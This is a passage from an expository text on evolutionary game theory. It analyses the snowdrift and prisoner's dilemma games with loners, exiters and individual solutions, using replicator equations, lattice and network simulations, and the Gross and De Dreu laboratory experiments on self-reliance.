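With *Q* = 0.5, the boundary is at *r* = 0.707. At *r* = 0.7, cooperators and defectors earn 0.51 each and the loners disappear. At *r* = 0.8, they earn only 0.36 and the loners take over. Zhong and colleagues got both outcomes in simulations of 10,000 players who all play one another. The losing side was usually gone after about 100 Monte Carlo steps, but took much longer to disappear close to the boundary.

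Their players add up payoffs over the whole population, so a noise of *K* = 0.1 has practically no effect. The gap of 0.01 per encounter at *r* = 0.7 adds up to about 100, so players always copy the better earner. Copying responds much more sharply to payoff differences than in replicator dynamics, but the boundary depends only on who earns more, which is the same in both.

The replicator equations show why all three strategies cannot persist together. Let *z* be the share of loners and *f* the share of cooperators among those who play, as in the prisoner's dilemma with loners. Two players who meet earn 2 between them if at least one shovels and nothing if both defect, so the participants average 1 − (1 − *f*)² in games with one another. This gives

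d*f*/d*t* = *f*(1 − *f*)(1 − *z*)(1 − *r* − *f*)

d*z*/d*t* = −*z*(1 − *z*)²[1 − (1 − *f*)² − *Q*].

In the snowdrift game, *f* moves towards 1 − *r* however many loners there are, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it could only fall. Loners decline while *f* is above 1 − √(1 − *Q*) and increase while it is below, so the outcome depends on which side of that threshold *f* settles. The three shares could all stay constant only if *r* were exactly √(1 − *Q*).

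### The all-loner state attracts but is not stable

When *r* is above the boundary, every population that contains some defectors ends up with only loners. As in the prisoner's dilemma, this state is still not stable, because a few cooperators can first draw the population far from it.

In a population of loners with a share *x* of cooperators and no defectors, a cooperator gets 1 instead of *Q* from each fellow cooperator, so it earns *x*(1 − *Q*) more than a loner on average. This advantage is tiny when *x* is tiny, but it is never negative, and it grows as cooperators spread until they take over the entire population.

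A few defectors are enough to bring the loners back, but the proportion of loners can fall a long way first. Suppose that *Q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.8, that 99 per cent of the population are loners, and that one in a thousand of the remaining players defects. Solving the two equations shows the loners falling to about 33 per cent before they recover. However close the population starts to the all-loner state, a small enough proportion of defectors among the participants allows a fall this large.

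The departure is slow at first because cooperators gain only by meeting one another, so their growth is proportional to the square of their share. At *Q* = 0.5, going from 1 to 2 per cent takes about ten times as long as going from 10 to 20 per cent, whereas under exponential growth both doublings would take the same time. Hauert and colleagues found the same slow departure from the all-loner state in the public goods game when each contributed dollar grows to less than two. They call that state "not Lyapunov stable", meaning that populations that start near it may not stay near it. The usual linear test cannot show whether the state is stable, because it gives growth rates of exactly zero. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting behaviour as brief bursts of cooperation between long periods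 in which loners prevail.

Takesue nevertheless describes the well-mixed snowdrift game with loners as having two asymptotically stable equilibria, the cooperator-defector mixture and the all-loner state. The payoff table doesn't support this, because the all-loner state is not asymptotically stable for any *r* and *Q*. Below the boundary, any population with both cooperators and defectors goes to the mixture, even if it starts with 99 per cent loners. Above the boundary, any such population goes to all loners. The description does fit Takesue's own game, because a lone cooperator there earns less than the players with individual solutions around it.

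The distinction would matter in a simulation with mutation. Zhong and colleagues include none, so a population that reaches 100 per cent loners stays there. If mutation produced just two cooperators among 10,000 players, each would earn 0.5 more in total than a loner at *Q* = 0.5. At *K* = 0.1, a loner who compared itself with one of them would copy it more than 99 per cent of the time, and a new burst of cooperation would begin.

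### Three phases on the lattice

On a 100 × 100 lattice with *K* = 0.1, Zhong and colleagues found three outcomes. When *r* is small, cooperators fill the lattice. At intermediate *r*, loners die out, and cooperators and defectors coexist in the same proportions as in the game without loners. When *r* is above a threshold that depends on *Q*, all three strategies persist.

Cooperators are therefore present in every phase, whereas without loners, defectors take over the lattice at high *r* and everyone earns nothing. At *Q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.8, loners would take over a well-mixed population, but cooperators and defectors survive on the lattice. At *r* = 0.65, the lattice preserves loners, which would disappear from a well-mixed population because the cooperator-defector mixture earns 0.58 per encounter.

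Within the three-strategy phase, a higher loner's payoff means more cooperators and fewer defectors. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to loners supporting cooperators' payoffs. At *r* = 0.65, a cooperator gets 0.35 from a defecting neighbour and 0.5 from a loner. Cyclic dominance would push the shares in the same direction. Raising *Q* makes loners replace defectors faster, which favours cooperators in the fixed-rate model. It also makes cooperators replace loners more slowly, which reduces the share of defectors. Takesue, who reran the game with mutation, also found that cooperation responds almost steadily to the loner's payoff, with no gap between two separate regions of coexistence.

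The population as a whole also earns more with loners than without them. But a lattice of defectors earns zero, so a population can earn more than that and still earn less than it would if everyone opted out. In the lattice version of the public goods game, Hauert and colleagues found that when the multiplier on contributions was low, the average payoff fell below what everyone would have earned as loners.

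### The cooperator share at which loners can enter

Zhong and colleagues used a simple approximation to locate the boundary of the three-strategy phase. In a well-mixed population, loners can spread only if the cooperators' share is below 1 − √(1 − *Q*). They assumed that the same threshold applies on the lattice. For a given *Q*, they then estimated the boundary as the value of *r* at which the cooperators' share in the lattice game without loners drops to this threshold.

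| Loner's payoff *Q* | Cooperator share below which loners can enter | Boundary in a well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16% | *r* = 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 29% | *r* = 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 45% | *r* = 0.55 |

For *Q* = 0.5, a well-mixed population has 29 per cent cooperators at *r* = 0.71. A lattice reduces cooperation when *r* is high, so the share of cooperators falls to 29 per cent at a lower *r*. The simulations are consistent with this, as loners die out at *r* = 0.55 and survive at *r* = 0.65.

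The approximation also accounts for what happens when the loner's payoff is almost as high as the payoff for mutual cooperation. In a well-mixed population, the boundary then falls towards *r* = 0, because even a few defectors bring the average payoff below *Q*. On the lattice, cooperators eliminate the defectors when *r* is small. Loners then have no defectors to replace, and their payoff is still slightly lower than the cooperators', so they can survive only once *r* is large enough for defectors to persist.

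The calculated boundary follows the simulated one quite well over the whole range of *Q*, but this agreement is not guaranteed, so the approximation summarises the simulations better than it explains them. The threshold comes from the average payoff 1 − (1 − *f*)², in which (1 − *f*)² is the chance that two randomly chosen participants both defect. Neighbours on a lattice are not randomly chosen, and copying tends to put defectors next to one another. Loners also need only a few places where they earn more than the players around them, rather than a higher payoff than the average participant.

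### Unequal payoffs within one strategy

Zhong and colleagues begin their explanation of coexistence with the number of different payoffs. When everyone plays everyone, there are only three at any moment, one for each strategy. Once the loners' payoff is the highest, every comparison between a loner and a participant favours the loner, and the participants vanish. On a lattice, a loner always earns 4*Q*, but a cooperator's or defector's payoff depends on its neighbours, so some participants earn more than the loners while others earn less.

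The payoffs at *Q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.65 make this concrete. A loner earns 2 in total. For a player with one loner among its four neighbours, the other three determine how it compares:

| The other three neighbours | A cooperator earns | A defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| Three defectors | 1.55 | 0.5 |
| One cooperator and two defectors | 2.2 | 2.15 |
| Two cooperators and one defector | 2.85 | 3.8 |
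| Three loners | 2 | 2 |

A cooperator or defector earns more than a loner if at least one of its neighbours cooperates. Otherwise, it earns at most as much as a loner. Loners therefore spread into areas that have lost their cooperators, and retreat where cooperators have defectors or other cooperators as neighbours.

Some inequality of this kind among players of the same strategy is necessary for all three strategies to persist. If players of each strategy all earned the same, coexistence would again require the strategies' payoffs to match exactly, which in a well-mixed population happens only at *r* = √(1 − *Q*). But inequality is not sufficient. At *r* = 0.55, the loners die out within about 100 steps, even though a player next to a loner still earns more than the loner if and only if it has one cooperating neighbour, just as at *r* = 0.65.

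The contest between cooperators and defectors does change between the two values. A lone cooperator surrounded by defectors earns 4(1 − *r*), and each of those defectors earns 1 + *r* if it has no other cooperating neighbour. The cooperator therefore earns more only when *r* is below 0.6. EvoLudo notes that even single cooperators can survive among defectors in the lattice snowdrift game. Below *r* = 0.6, isolated cooperators can start new clusters throughout the defectors' territory, which leaves few places without a cooperator nearby. Above that value, defectors tend to eliminate them, and larger areas open up for loners. This calculation ignores larger clusters, so it locates the boundary only approximately.

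### Steps in the curves and the effect of noise

At *K* = 0.1, the share of cooperators falls in steps as *r* increases, staying nearly level over some ranges and then dropping. Zhong and colleagues attribute these steps to the small number of possible neighbourhoods. If positions don't matter, four neighbours with three strategies can form only 15 combinations, so cooperators and defectors each have at most 15 possible payoffs. With very little noise, copying depends only on which of two payoffs is larger. A small increase in *r* changes all the payoffs but usually not their order, so the shares hardly change. They shift when two payoffs swap order, as the lone cooperator's and its neighbours' do at *r* = 0.6.

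More noise blurs such swaps. The following table gives the chance that a defector copies a lone cooperator just before and just after this one:

| Noise *K* | Chance of copying at *r* = 0.55 | Chance of copying at *r* = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 65% | 35% |
| 1.0 | 56% | 44% |

Zhong and colleagues tested these three noise levels with *Q* = 0.3. The steps became less distinct as the noise increased, and cooperation fell gradually at the highest values of *r*. They compare this with lattices where players have more neighbours, on which the curves for the snowdrift game without loners are also smoother. With more neighbours, there are more possible payoffs, and fewer players are affected when two payoffs swap rank.

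### Oscillations in the shares

At *Q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.65, the shares of all three strategies kept oscillating in the simulation. At *r* = 0.55, the loners died out, and the shares of cooperators and defectors then fluctuated only slightly. Zhong and colleagues compare the oscillations to those in rock-paper-scissors games and see them as a natural result of strategies continually replacing one another.

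In the prisoner's dilemma with loners, however, the overall shares stayed steady despite the same continual replacement. Szabó and Hauert used a lattice of 360,000 players for that game, while the snowdrift simulations had only 10,000. If areas of similar size fluctuate independently in both games, the overall shares should fluctuate about six times as much on the smaller lattice. The oscillations in the snowdrift game could therefore be random fluctuations made visible by the small lattice, rather than a rhythm shared by the whole population. Repeating the run on larger lattices would test this, because random fluctuations would shrink but a shared rhythm would persist.

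## An exit option in the prisoner's dilemma

A loner and its partner receive the same payoff. In *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation*, Shen, Jusup and colleagues (2020) instead studied exiters, who receive a small payoff *e* and leave their partners with nothing. In the example of the two workers, only the exiter finds other work, and the other earns nothing.

| Prisoner's dilemma with exit | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner exits |
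|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | *b* | 0 | 0 |
| Exit | *e* | *e* | *e* |

The temptation *b* lies between 1 and 2, and *e* between 0 and 1. Without exiters, the game is the simplified prisoner's dilemma, and without defectors it is a stag hunt in which the hare is worth *e*. Takesue therefore describes it as a combination of the two. The payoff a loner leaves its partner changes which states are stable in a well-mixed population, although Shen and colleagues thought it hardly mattered.

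### Why exiters take over a well-mixed population

If *x* is the share of cooperators, a cooperator earns *x* on average, a defector *bx* and an exiter *e*. As in the loner game, defectors always earn more than cooperators, so no mixture of all three strategies can be an equilibrium. Four equilibria remain, and only one is stable.

| Equilibrium | What happens to a small disturbance |
|---|---|
| All cooperators | Defectors spread, since they earn *b* against 1 |
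| All defectors | Exiters spread, since they earn *e* against 0 |
| Cooperators and exiters, with a share *e* of cooperators | Any change in the cooperators' share grows, and defectors spread too, since they earn *be* against *e* |
| All exiters | Cooperators and defectors both die out, since they earn almost nothing against *e* |

Every population that starts with all three strategies ends with only exiters. As long as cooperators are common, defectors gain on them, so the cooperators' share of the population must eventually fall below *e*/*b*, which is about 21 per cent when *b* = 1.4 and *e* = 0.3. Below that threshold, defectors earn less than *e* and cooperators earn even less than defectors. Cooperators therefore become still scarcer, and the exiters' advantage grows.

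The loner game also ends with only the safe option, but a few cooperators can start a new burst of cooperation there, which is not possible in this game. At *e* = 0.3, even with no defectors, cooperators can increase only if they already make up more than 30 per cent of the population.

This result applies to one-shot games, in which players meet once and know nothing of each other's past. Shen and colleagues found that the exit option does allow cooperation to flourish in a well-mixed population if players meet repeatedly or have reputations.

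### What survives on the square lattice

On the lattice, Shen and colleagues used the Fermi rule with *K* = 0.1 and no mutation. Which strategies survived depended on the temptation and the exit payoff:

| Surviving strategies | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Exiters only | *e* above about 0.52 |
| Cooperators and defectors | *b* below about 1.04, with a lower *e* |
| Cooperators only | A narrow range of *e* just below the exiters' region, and *e* near 0.3 when *b* is above 1.9 |
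| All three | Most of the remaining range |

The boundary at *b* = 1.04 is close to the point where cooperators would die out without exiters, which *Prediction of social dilemmas in networked populations via graph neural networks* (2024) puts at about 1.034. The same study reran the exit game at *b* = 1.4 and *e* = 0.6, and again only exiters survived.

Like loners, exiters disappear at low temptation because they have too few defectors to replace. Takesue (2025), in *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions*, reran the game on larger lattices and found the mixture of cooperators and defectors at *b* = 1.02 for exit payoffs up to 0.5.

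Where all three strategies survive, they replace one another in the same cycle as in the loner game, but cooperators replace exiters less easily than they replace loners. A pair of cooperators does better than the loners around it whatever the loner's payoff, but it does better than surrounding exiters only if *e* is below 0.25. At higher exit payoffs, cooperators need larger groups to spread.

### How cooperators end up alone

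The most surprising outcome is that cooperators take over the whole lattice at temptation values at which they would have died out if exiters had never been present. At *b* = 1.4, this happens when *e* is between about 0.49 and 0.52.

The exiters first eliminate the defectors. Suppose the three strategies start with equal shares at random positions, with *b* = 1.4 and *e* = 0.5. An exiter then earns 2, while the average defector earns about 1.9 and the average cooperator about 1.3, so defectors and cooperators both decline. But about one cooperator in nine starts with three or more cooperating neighbours and earns at least 3, so a few clusters of cooperators can survive.

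Exiters weaken the defectors next to these clusters. A defector on the straight edge of a cluster has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1.4, so it usually becomes an exiter if it compares itself with one. Only defectors with two or more cooperating neighbours, for example in a notch in the cluster's edge, earn more than the exiters. Once the last defector is gone, the cooperators and exiters play a stag hunt, and the cooperators spread until they fill the lattice.

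How far cooperators can spread in this final stage depends on *e* alone, since *b* no longer affects anyone's payoff. A rough calculation gives the limit. Imagine a large block of cooperators with a new row partly built along one side:

- The exiter just past the end of the row has two cooperating neighbours. One is in the finished edge behind it and earns 3. The other is the last cooperator in the row and earns 2.
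- The last cooperator in the row has two exiting neighbours, who each earn 4*e*.

Let *p* be the probability that the exiter copies the last cooperator when it compares itself with it. It almost always copies the cooperator behind it, so the row gets longer at a rate proportional to 1 + *p*. The last cooperator copies either of its exiting neighbours with probability 1 − *p*, so the row gets shorter at a rate proportional to 2(1 − *p*). The two rates are equal when *p* = 1/3. At *K* = 0.1 this means

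4*e* = 2 + 0.1 × ln 2, or *e* ≈ 0.517.

Below this value a row tends to grow once it has started, and above it the block shrinks from its corners. This threshold is very close to the 0.52 at which exiters take over in the simulations. Cooperators can still spread when *e* is slightly above 0.5 because, although a corner cooperator then earns a little less than the exiters next to it, the cooperators in the solid edge behind it earn much more.

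In the exiters' region the extinctions happen in the opposite order. Cooperators die out first, which leaves defectors with nobody to exploit, and exiters then replace them. At *b* = 1.4, raising the exit payoff from 0.51 to 0.53 moves the population from the cooperators' region into the exiters' region. The average payoff per meeting falls from 1 to 0.53, because the better exit option removes the cooperators who would otherwise have taken over.

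The cooperators' victory also depends on the defectors being unable to return. Takesue found that even very rare mutation usually destroys full cooperation.

### Raising the exit payoff at *b* = 1.4

Between the extremes, raising the exiters' payoff *e* can reduce their share. At *b* = 1.4, Shen and colleagues found that the share starts to rise when *e* reaches about 0.21, falls as *e* goes from about 0.30 to about 0.44, and then rises again.

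Counting cooperating neighbours helps explain this. With *n* cooperating neighbours, a defector earns *bn*, a cooperator earns *n* and an exiter earns 4*e*. As *e* increases, the exiter's payoff overtakes the possible payoffs of defectors and cooperators one by one. Only three of these crossings occur below *e* = 0.52, and the simulations show three changes in the same order.

| As *e* rises, exiters start to earn more than | Predicted *e* | Observed *e* | Exiters' share then |
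|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators with one cooperating neighbour | 0.25 | 0.21 | Rises |
| Defectors with one cooperating neighbour | *b*/4 = 0.35 | 0.30 | Falls |
| Cooperators with two cooperating neighbours | 0.50 | 0.44 | Rises |

The count gives the positions of the changes but not their direction. The model with fixed replacement rates, already applied to the loner game, helps determine the direction.

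At the first change, paired cooperators lose their advantage over exiters, so cooperators replace exiters more slowly. If the three strategies start with equal shares and this rate halves, defectors fall from 33 to 20 per cent, while exiters and cooperators rise to 40 per cent each. Defectors decline because fewer new cooperators appear for them to exploit.

At the second change, exiters replace defectors faster because they can now replace those that still have one cooperator to exploit. If the shares again start equal and this rate doubles, cooperators rise to 50 per cent, while exiters and defectors fall to 25 per cent each. Exiters remove the defectors that were limiting the cooperators, and the cooperators then take sites from the exiters. Takesue mentions a local peak in cooperation as a notable feature of this game.

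The third change works like the first. Cooperators in 2 × 2 blocks lose their advantage, exiters become more common, and defectors become scarcer. If this continues until the defectors die out, the remaining cooperators compete only with exiters. That fits the simulations, where cooperators take over the lattice at an *e* of about 0.49, soon after the exiters' share begins to rise a second time.

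All three changes occur at exit payoffs 0.04 to 0.06 lower than predicted. Noise in copying is the likely reason, because it shifts the balance before the two payoffs are equal. At *e* = 0.21 a paired cooperator still earns 0.16 more than an exiter, yet it copies the exiter in about 17 per cent of comparisons. The corresponding figures are 12 per cent for the defector at *e* = 0.30 and 8 per cent for the block member at *e* = 0.44. With less noise, the changes should occur closer to the predicted values.

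The agreement is encouraging, but it covers only one value of the temptation *b*. Repeating the measurements at several values would be a stronger test. The first and third changes should stay where they are, while the second should move up with *b*, to about 0.40 at *b* = 1.6 before allowing for noise.

### Where neighbour counting fails

The count is less accurate at predicting when cooperators will take over. In simulations, they take over at a lower exit payoff when the temptation is higher. At *b* = 1.6, Takesue found that the cooperators' share varied between 7 and 29 per cent at lower exit payoffs, then jumped to 100 per cent at *e* = 0.46. At *b* = 1.4 the corresponding value is about 0.49. The count would suggest the opposite order, because a defector with one cooperating neighbour earns more than an exiter until *e* reaches *b*/4, so exiters should need a higher payoff to eliminate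 defectors when the temptation is higher.

The failure is clearest when *b* is above 1.9. Cooperators then take over at an *e* of only about 0.3, although exiters could replace defectors with one cooperating neighbour only at an *e* of about *b*/4, which is at least 0.475. Comparing the payoffs of exiters and defectors therefore doesn't explain why defectors die out. Payoffs do explain why any cooperators that outlive the defectors can spread easily, since a cooperator in a 2 × 2 block earns 2 and an exiter only 1.2.

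Near this temptation, defectors can break up small blocks of cooperators much more easily. A defector beside a 2 × 2 block earns *b*, and each member of the block earns 2. When a member compares itself with the defector, it almost never copies it at *b* = 1.4, but does so about 27 per cent of the time at *b* = 1.9. This hurts cooperators, so by itself it cannot explain why they end up occupying the whole lattice.

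In the fixed-rate model, defectors become scarcer when they replace cooperators faster, which suggests a possible answer. At a very high temptation, defectors may become so scarce that they die out while a few clusters of cooperators survive in places the defectors never reached. Counting the neighbours around two players cannot show this, because the outcome depends on how widely the strategies' numbers swing and which strategy reaches zero first. Tracking the last surviving defectors and cooperators in many runs would show whether this happens.

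If the explanation is right, lattice size should matter too. On a small lattice, the last cooperators can easily die out by chance before the defectors do, and then the exiters win. A larger lattice has more places where a cluster of cooperators might survive, and one large enough cluster can eventually take over the whole lattice.

### Other networks

Shen and colleagues also ran the game on three other kinds of network. The first was a small-world network, a lattice in which 3 per cent of the links are rewired to distant players. For the basic rock-paper-scissors game, Szabó, Szolnoki and Izsák found in *Rock-scissors-paper game on regular small-world networks* that a rewired square lattice begins to oscillate as a whole only when about 6.7 per cent of its links are random. With 3 per cent, the local cycles should therefore remain out of step, and the exit game should behave much as it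 does on the lattice. But the threshold is not the same for every game, and in the loner game rewiring 3 per cent of the links was enough to cause global oscillations when the temptation was high.

The second kind is a random regular network, like the random graph used for the loner game. On this network, the exit game can develop network-wide oscillations large enough to wipe out the exiters. Defectors then replace the cooperators, and everyone earns nothing, even though each player could have earned a guaranteed *e* by exiting. At the same payoffs, exiters on the lattice might be in no danger of dying out.

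In the basic rock-paper-scissors game, such oscillations can bring strategies close to extinction. On a random regular network with four partners each, Szabó, Szolnoki and Izsák found that the cycle encloses 98 per cent of the triangle of possible shares. Each strategy in turn becomes so rare that, in a finite population, an ordinary fluctuation can eliminate it. Szolnoki and Szabó found in *Phase transitions for rock-scissors-paper game on different networks* that the cycle encloses 75 per cent of the triangle with three partners, while with six it grows until only one strategy is left.

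They also tested why random links have this effect. The threshold for global oscillations was about 7 per cent on every two-dimensional lattice they tried, whether or not it had clusters in which a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, so the breaking up of such clusters by rewiring does not explain the effect. The threshold fell to about 1 per cent on a three-dimensional lattice and rose to 21 per cent on a long ladder-shaped one, so it depends on how far apart players are before the rewiring. Distant regions of a ladder have very few routes between them, and it takes many shortcuts to bring their cycles into step.

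The exit game differs from the loner game if the defectors disappear first. Cooperators and exiters are then left in a stag hunt that either can win, depending on *e* and on how the surviving cooperators are grouped. In the loner game, the cooperators would be sure to win, provided that at least two neighbouring cooperators remained and did not die out by chance.

In the third kind, a scale-free network, a few hubs have very many partners and many other players have only a few. Shen and colleagues found that cooperators occupy the hubs and that the three strategies no longer replace one another in a cycle.

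Hubs have an advantage because their payoffs add up over many partners. Suppose a cooperating hub has 50 partners, 30 of whom cooperate. It earns 30, while a defector with two partners earns at most 2.8 at *b* = 1.4. If the defector compares itself with the hub, it is practically certain to become a cooperator, which raises the hub's payoff further. A defecting hub may earn even more at first, but its partners copy it, so it gradually loses the cooperators it was exploiting. An exiting hub with 50 partners earns 50*e* whatever they do, so a cooperating hub of the same size earns more if more than a fraction *e* of its partners cooperate.

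This is the same threshold as in the well-mixed stag hunt, but here it applies to one player's partners rather than to the whole population. Once a cooperating hub is above the threshold, neither exiters nor defectors with few partners can easily displace it, which removes the step in the cycle where defectors replace cooperators. On the square lattice, every player has four partners and no position is secure in this way, so cooperators keep losing sites to defectors and have to regain them from exiters.

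## An individual solution in the snowdrift game: equilibria and lattice results

The individual solution comes from experiments with people. Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, describe a small village that faces a flood. The villagers can work together on one dam that protects everybody, including those who didn't help, or they can each build a dam around their own house. A private dam may cost more than a share of the communal one, but it works whatever the neighbours do. Gross and De Dreu see the same choice between private and public schools, and between cars and public transport.

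A villager with a private dam does not work on the communal dam, so anyone who builds it has to do that villager's share. The villager is not a free rider, however, because the communal dam would bring them no further benefit.

### The choice in the laboratory

Gross and De Dreu put 160 participants into 40 groups of four and divided the groups between two experiments. Each participant received 10 points a round for 10 rounds. In every round they could put points into a shared pool or a private pool, or keep them. Participants kept their uninvested points if they reached their private target or if the group reached its shared target of 160. Otherwise they lost everything. After each round, everyone saw how the other members had divided their points.

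The shared target stayed the same throughout the experiment, while the private target was 40, 50, 60, 70 or 80 points in different blocks. A fair share of the shared target was 40 points, so the private solution required one to two times as many points as cooperating.

The private solution was certain, whereas the shared one could fail. A participant who pays a fair share keeps 60 points if the group succeeds and nothing if it fails. The last column of this table shows how likely success must be for the fair share to pay better on average:

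| Private target | Cost relative to a fair share | Points left after solving it privately | Chance of group success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 60 | Never better |
| 50 | 1.25 | 50 | 83% |
| 60 | 1.5 | 40 | 67% |
| 70 | 1.75 | 30 | 50% |
| 80 | 2 | 20 | 33% |

These figures are rough, because participants could watch the shared pool fill up and change their plans.

In the first experiment, 80 per cent of participants solved the problem collectively when the private solution cost twice a fair share. When the private solution cost the same as a fair share, 99 per cent solved it individually. On average, groups switched to the shared solution once the private one cost more than about 1.7 times a fair share.

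Gross and De Dreu interpret this as a strong tendency towards self-reliance. But at a ratio of 1.7, the private solution leaves a participant with 32 points, and a fair contribution does better on average only if the group has at least a 53 per cent chance of success. People with ordinary doubts about the other three participants could make the same choices without preferring independence. Gross and De Dreu accept that their design cannot cleanly separate these motives.

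Two findings are evidence that self-reliance is not just selfishness. In a separate task, participants divided money between themselves and a stranger. The more generous ones contributed slightly more to the shared pool, but generosity was not correlated with investment in the private pool. Free riders and contributors were also about equally likely to switch to the private solution as it became cheaper. Caution could explain both findings equally well.

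Even at the highest private cost, 15 per cent of participants relied on the private solution. Another 26 per cent paid less than a fair share without trying to protect themselves, while 40 per cent paid more than a fair share to make up the shortfall. Groups wasted the most points at intermediate private costs, where some members paid into the shared pool while others used the private solution.

The second experiment let participants punish one another after each round, which took one point from the punisher and three from the target. More groups then solved the problem collectively, but free riding did not decrease and average earnings fell. Participants who contributed more than their share mostly punished those who invested privately, and the private investors punished them in return.

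A follow-up, *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020), tested 50 groups of four and removed the private solution in some blocks. Without it, 78 per cent of the groups cooperated successfully. Cooperation declined steadily as a private solution became available and then cheaper. At the lowest price, which equalled a fair share, none of the groups with equal resources reached the shared target, and 93 per cent of their members solved the problem alone.

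In half of the groups, two members received twice as many points as the other two. When the private solution was cheapest, 26 per cent of these groups still reached the shared target. But the gap in earnings between richer and poorer members widened as the private solution became cheaper, because richer members could more easily afford it and poorer ones often failed to solve the problem at all.

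Expectations about other people matter too. In *The effect of trusting contexts in social dilemmas*, Lo Iacono, Sonmez and Fairbrother (2024) had participants play a trust game before facing a similar choice. Groups whose first game rewarded trust reached the shared target more often, and their members relied less on private solutions.

### The two-player game

Takesue (preprint 2024; *Applied Mathematics and Computation*, 2025) reduced this dilemma to a two-player game. Solving the problem is worth *b* to each player. The shared solution has a total cost of 2*c*, which two cooperators split equally and a lone cooperator bears in full. A player can also solve the problem individually at a cost of *c*<sub>I</sub>.

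| Snowdrift game with an individual solution | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner has an individual solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | *b* − *c* | *b* − 2*c* | *b* − 2*c* |
| Defect | *b* | 0 | 0 |
| Individual solution | *b* − *c*<sub>I</sub> | *b* − *c*<sub>I</sub> | *b* − *c*<sub>I</sub> |

Takesue assumes that *c* < *c*<sub>I</sub> < 2*c* < *b*. Even a lone cooperator therefore gains something.

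The two drivers at the snowdrift fit this table with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. Suppose either driver can also turn round and take a longer road home at a cost of 1.6. A driver who does so earns 1.4 whatever the other does. A driver who shovels while the other takes the longer road clears the snow alone and earns 1.

Each pair of strategies forms a simpler game:

- Cooperators and defectors play a snowdrift game, since *b* > *b* − *c* > *b* − 2*c* > 0.
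- Cooperators and players with individual solutions play a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation yields *b* − *c*, the safe option yields *b* − *c*<sub>I</sub>, and cooperating alone yields only *b* − 2*c*.
- Between defectors and players with individual solutions there is no dilemma. Defectors earn nothing, and the others earn *b* − *c*<sub>I</sub>.

Takesue points out in *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (2026) that a player earns the same from a partner who defects as from one who chooses an individual solution.

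The two kinds of partner do affect the pair's total earnings differently. A cooperator and a defector spend 2*c* between them, the same as two cooperators. A cooperator and a player with an individual solution spend 2*c* + *c*<sub>I</sub>, although 2*c* would have solved the problem for both. In the drivers example, this pair earns 2.4 in total, against 2.8 if both take the long road and 4 if neither does and at least one shovels. The same duplication of effort wasted points in Gross and De Dreu's mixed groups.

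Their experiment can be put on the same scale. A participant whose problem is solved has 100 points minus any contributions, so *b* is 100 and *c* is 40. Dividing by 40 gives *c* = 1, *b* = 2.5 and a *c*<sub>I</sub> between 1 and 2. The main difference is that a lone cooperator in Takesue's game still earns *b* − 2*c*, whereas a contributor without support in the experiment lost everything, because nobody had enough points to reach the shared target alone. Takesue's game also leaves out the experiment's groups of four and the chance to adjust from round to round.

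### Two stable states in a well-mixed population

Defectors and players with individual solutions affect a partner's payoff in the same way, so average payoffs depend only on the share of cooperators, *x*.

| Strategy | Average payoff | With *b* = 3.6, *c* = 1 and *c*<sub>I</sub> = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | *b* − 2*c* + *cx* | 1.6 + *x* |
| Defect | *bx* | 3.6*x* |
| Individual solution | *b* − *c*<sub>I</sub> | 2.0 |

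When almost everyone has an individual solution, *x* is close to zero. Cooperators then earn about *b* − 2*c* and defectors almost nothing, both less than *b* − *c*<sub>I</sub>. The state in which everyone has one is therefore stable for all values the model allows.

Rare cooperators cannot invade a population of players who choose the individual solution, because cooperators earn more than these players only when their share exceeds 2 − *c*<sub>I</sub>/*c*. Even at *c*<sub>I</sub> = 1.9 and *c* = 1, this threshold is 10 per cent of the population, far more than rare mutations could supply. In a population of loners, by contrast, even a few cooperators can spread.

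The other possible stable state is the usual snowdrift mixture. Cooperators and defectors earn the same when the cooperators' share is

*x* = (*b* − 2*c*)/(*b* − *c*),

and each of them then earns *b*(*b* − 2*c*)/(*b* − *c*). A few players with individual solutions die out if this is more than *b* − *c*<sub>I</sub>. Multiplying out and rearranging gives Takesue's condition for the mixture to be stable:

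(*b* − *c*)(*c*<sub>I</sub> − *c*) > *c*².

Takesue illustrates the two cases with *c* = 1. At *b* = 3 and *c*<sub>I</sub> = 1.2, the left side is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is below 1, so the mixture is unstable. Half of its members cooperate and everyone earns 1.5, but an individual solution yields 1.8. Any population that starts with all three strategies ends with only individual solutions. At *b* = 3.6 and *c*<sub>I</sub> = 1.6, the left side is 2.6 × 0.6 = 1.56, so the mixture is stable. About 62 per cent of its members cooperate and everyone earns 2.22, compared with 2.0 for an individual solution.

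Takesue obtains the condition by linearising the replicator equations around the mixture, which gives two growth rates. The first describes how cooperators and defectors return to their usual proportions, and it is always negative. The second describes the growth of a small group of players with individual solutions. It equals their payoff minus the mixture's, which is 0.3 and −0.22 in the two examples.

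Takesue confirmed the boundary by simulating 14,400 players who all played one another, starting each run at the mixture. Individual solutions took over on one side of the boundary, and the mixture persisted on the other.

The condition can also be written as *c*<sub>I</sub> > *bc*/(*b* − *c*), which gives the lowest price of an individual solution at which the mixture can resist it. With *c* = 1:

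| Benefit *b* | Cooperators in the mixture | Mixture is stable if *c*<sub>I</sub> exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 9% | 1.91 |
| 2.3 | 23% | 1.77 |
| 2.6 | 38% | 1.63 |
| 3.0 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 3.6 | 62% | 1.38 |

When the benefit only slightly exceeds the full cost of the job, almost all players in the mixture of cooperators and defectors defect. They earn so little that even a costly individual solution would leave them better off.

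At *b* = 2.5, which corresponds to Gross and De Dreu's experiment, the boundary is at 1.67. This is close to the ratio of 1.7 at which their groups switched, but the match is probably a coincidence, because their participants planned ahead in groups of four and lost everything if a contribution failed.

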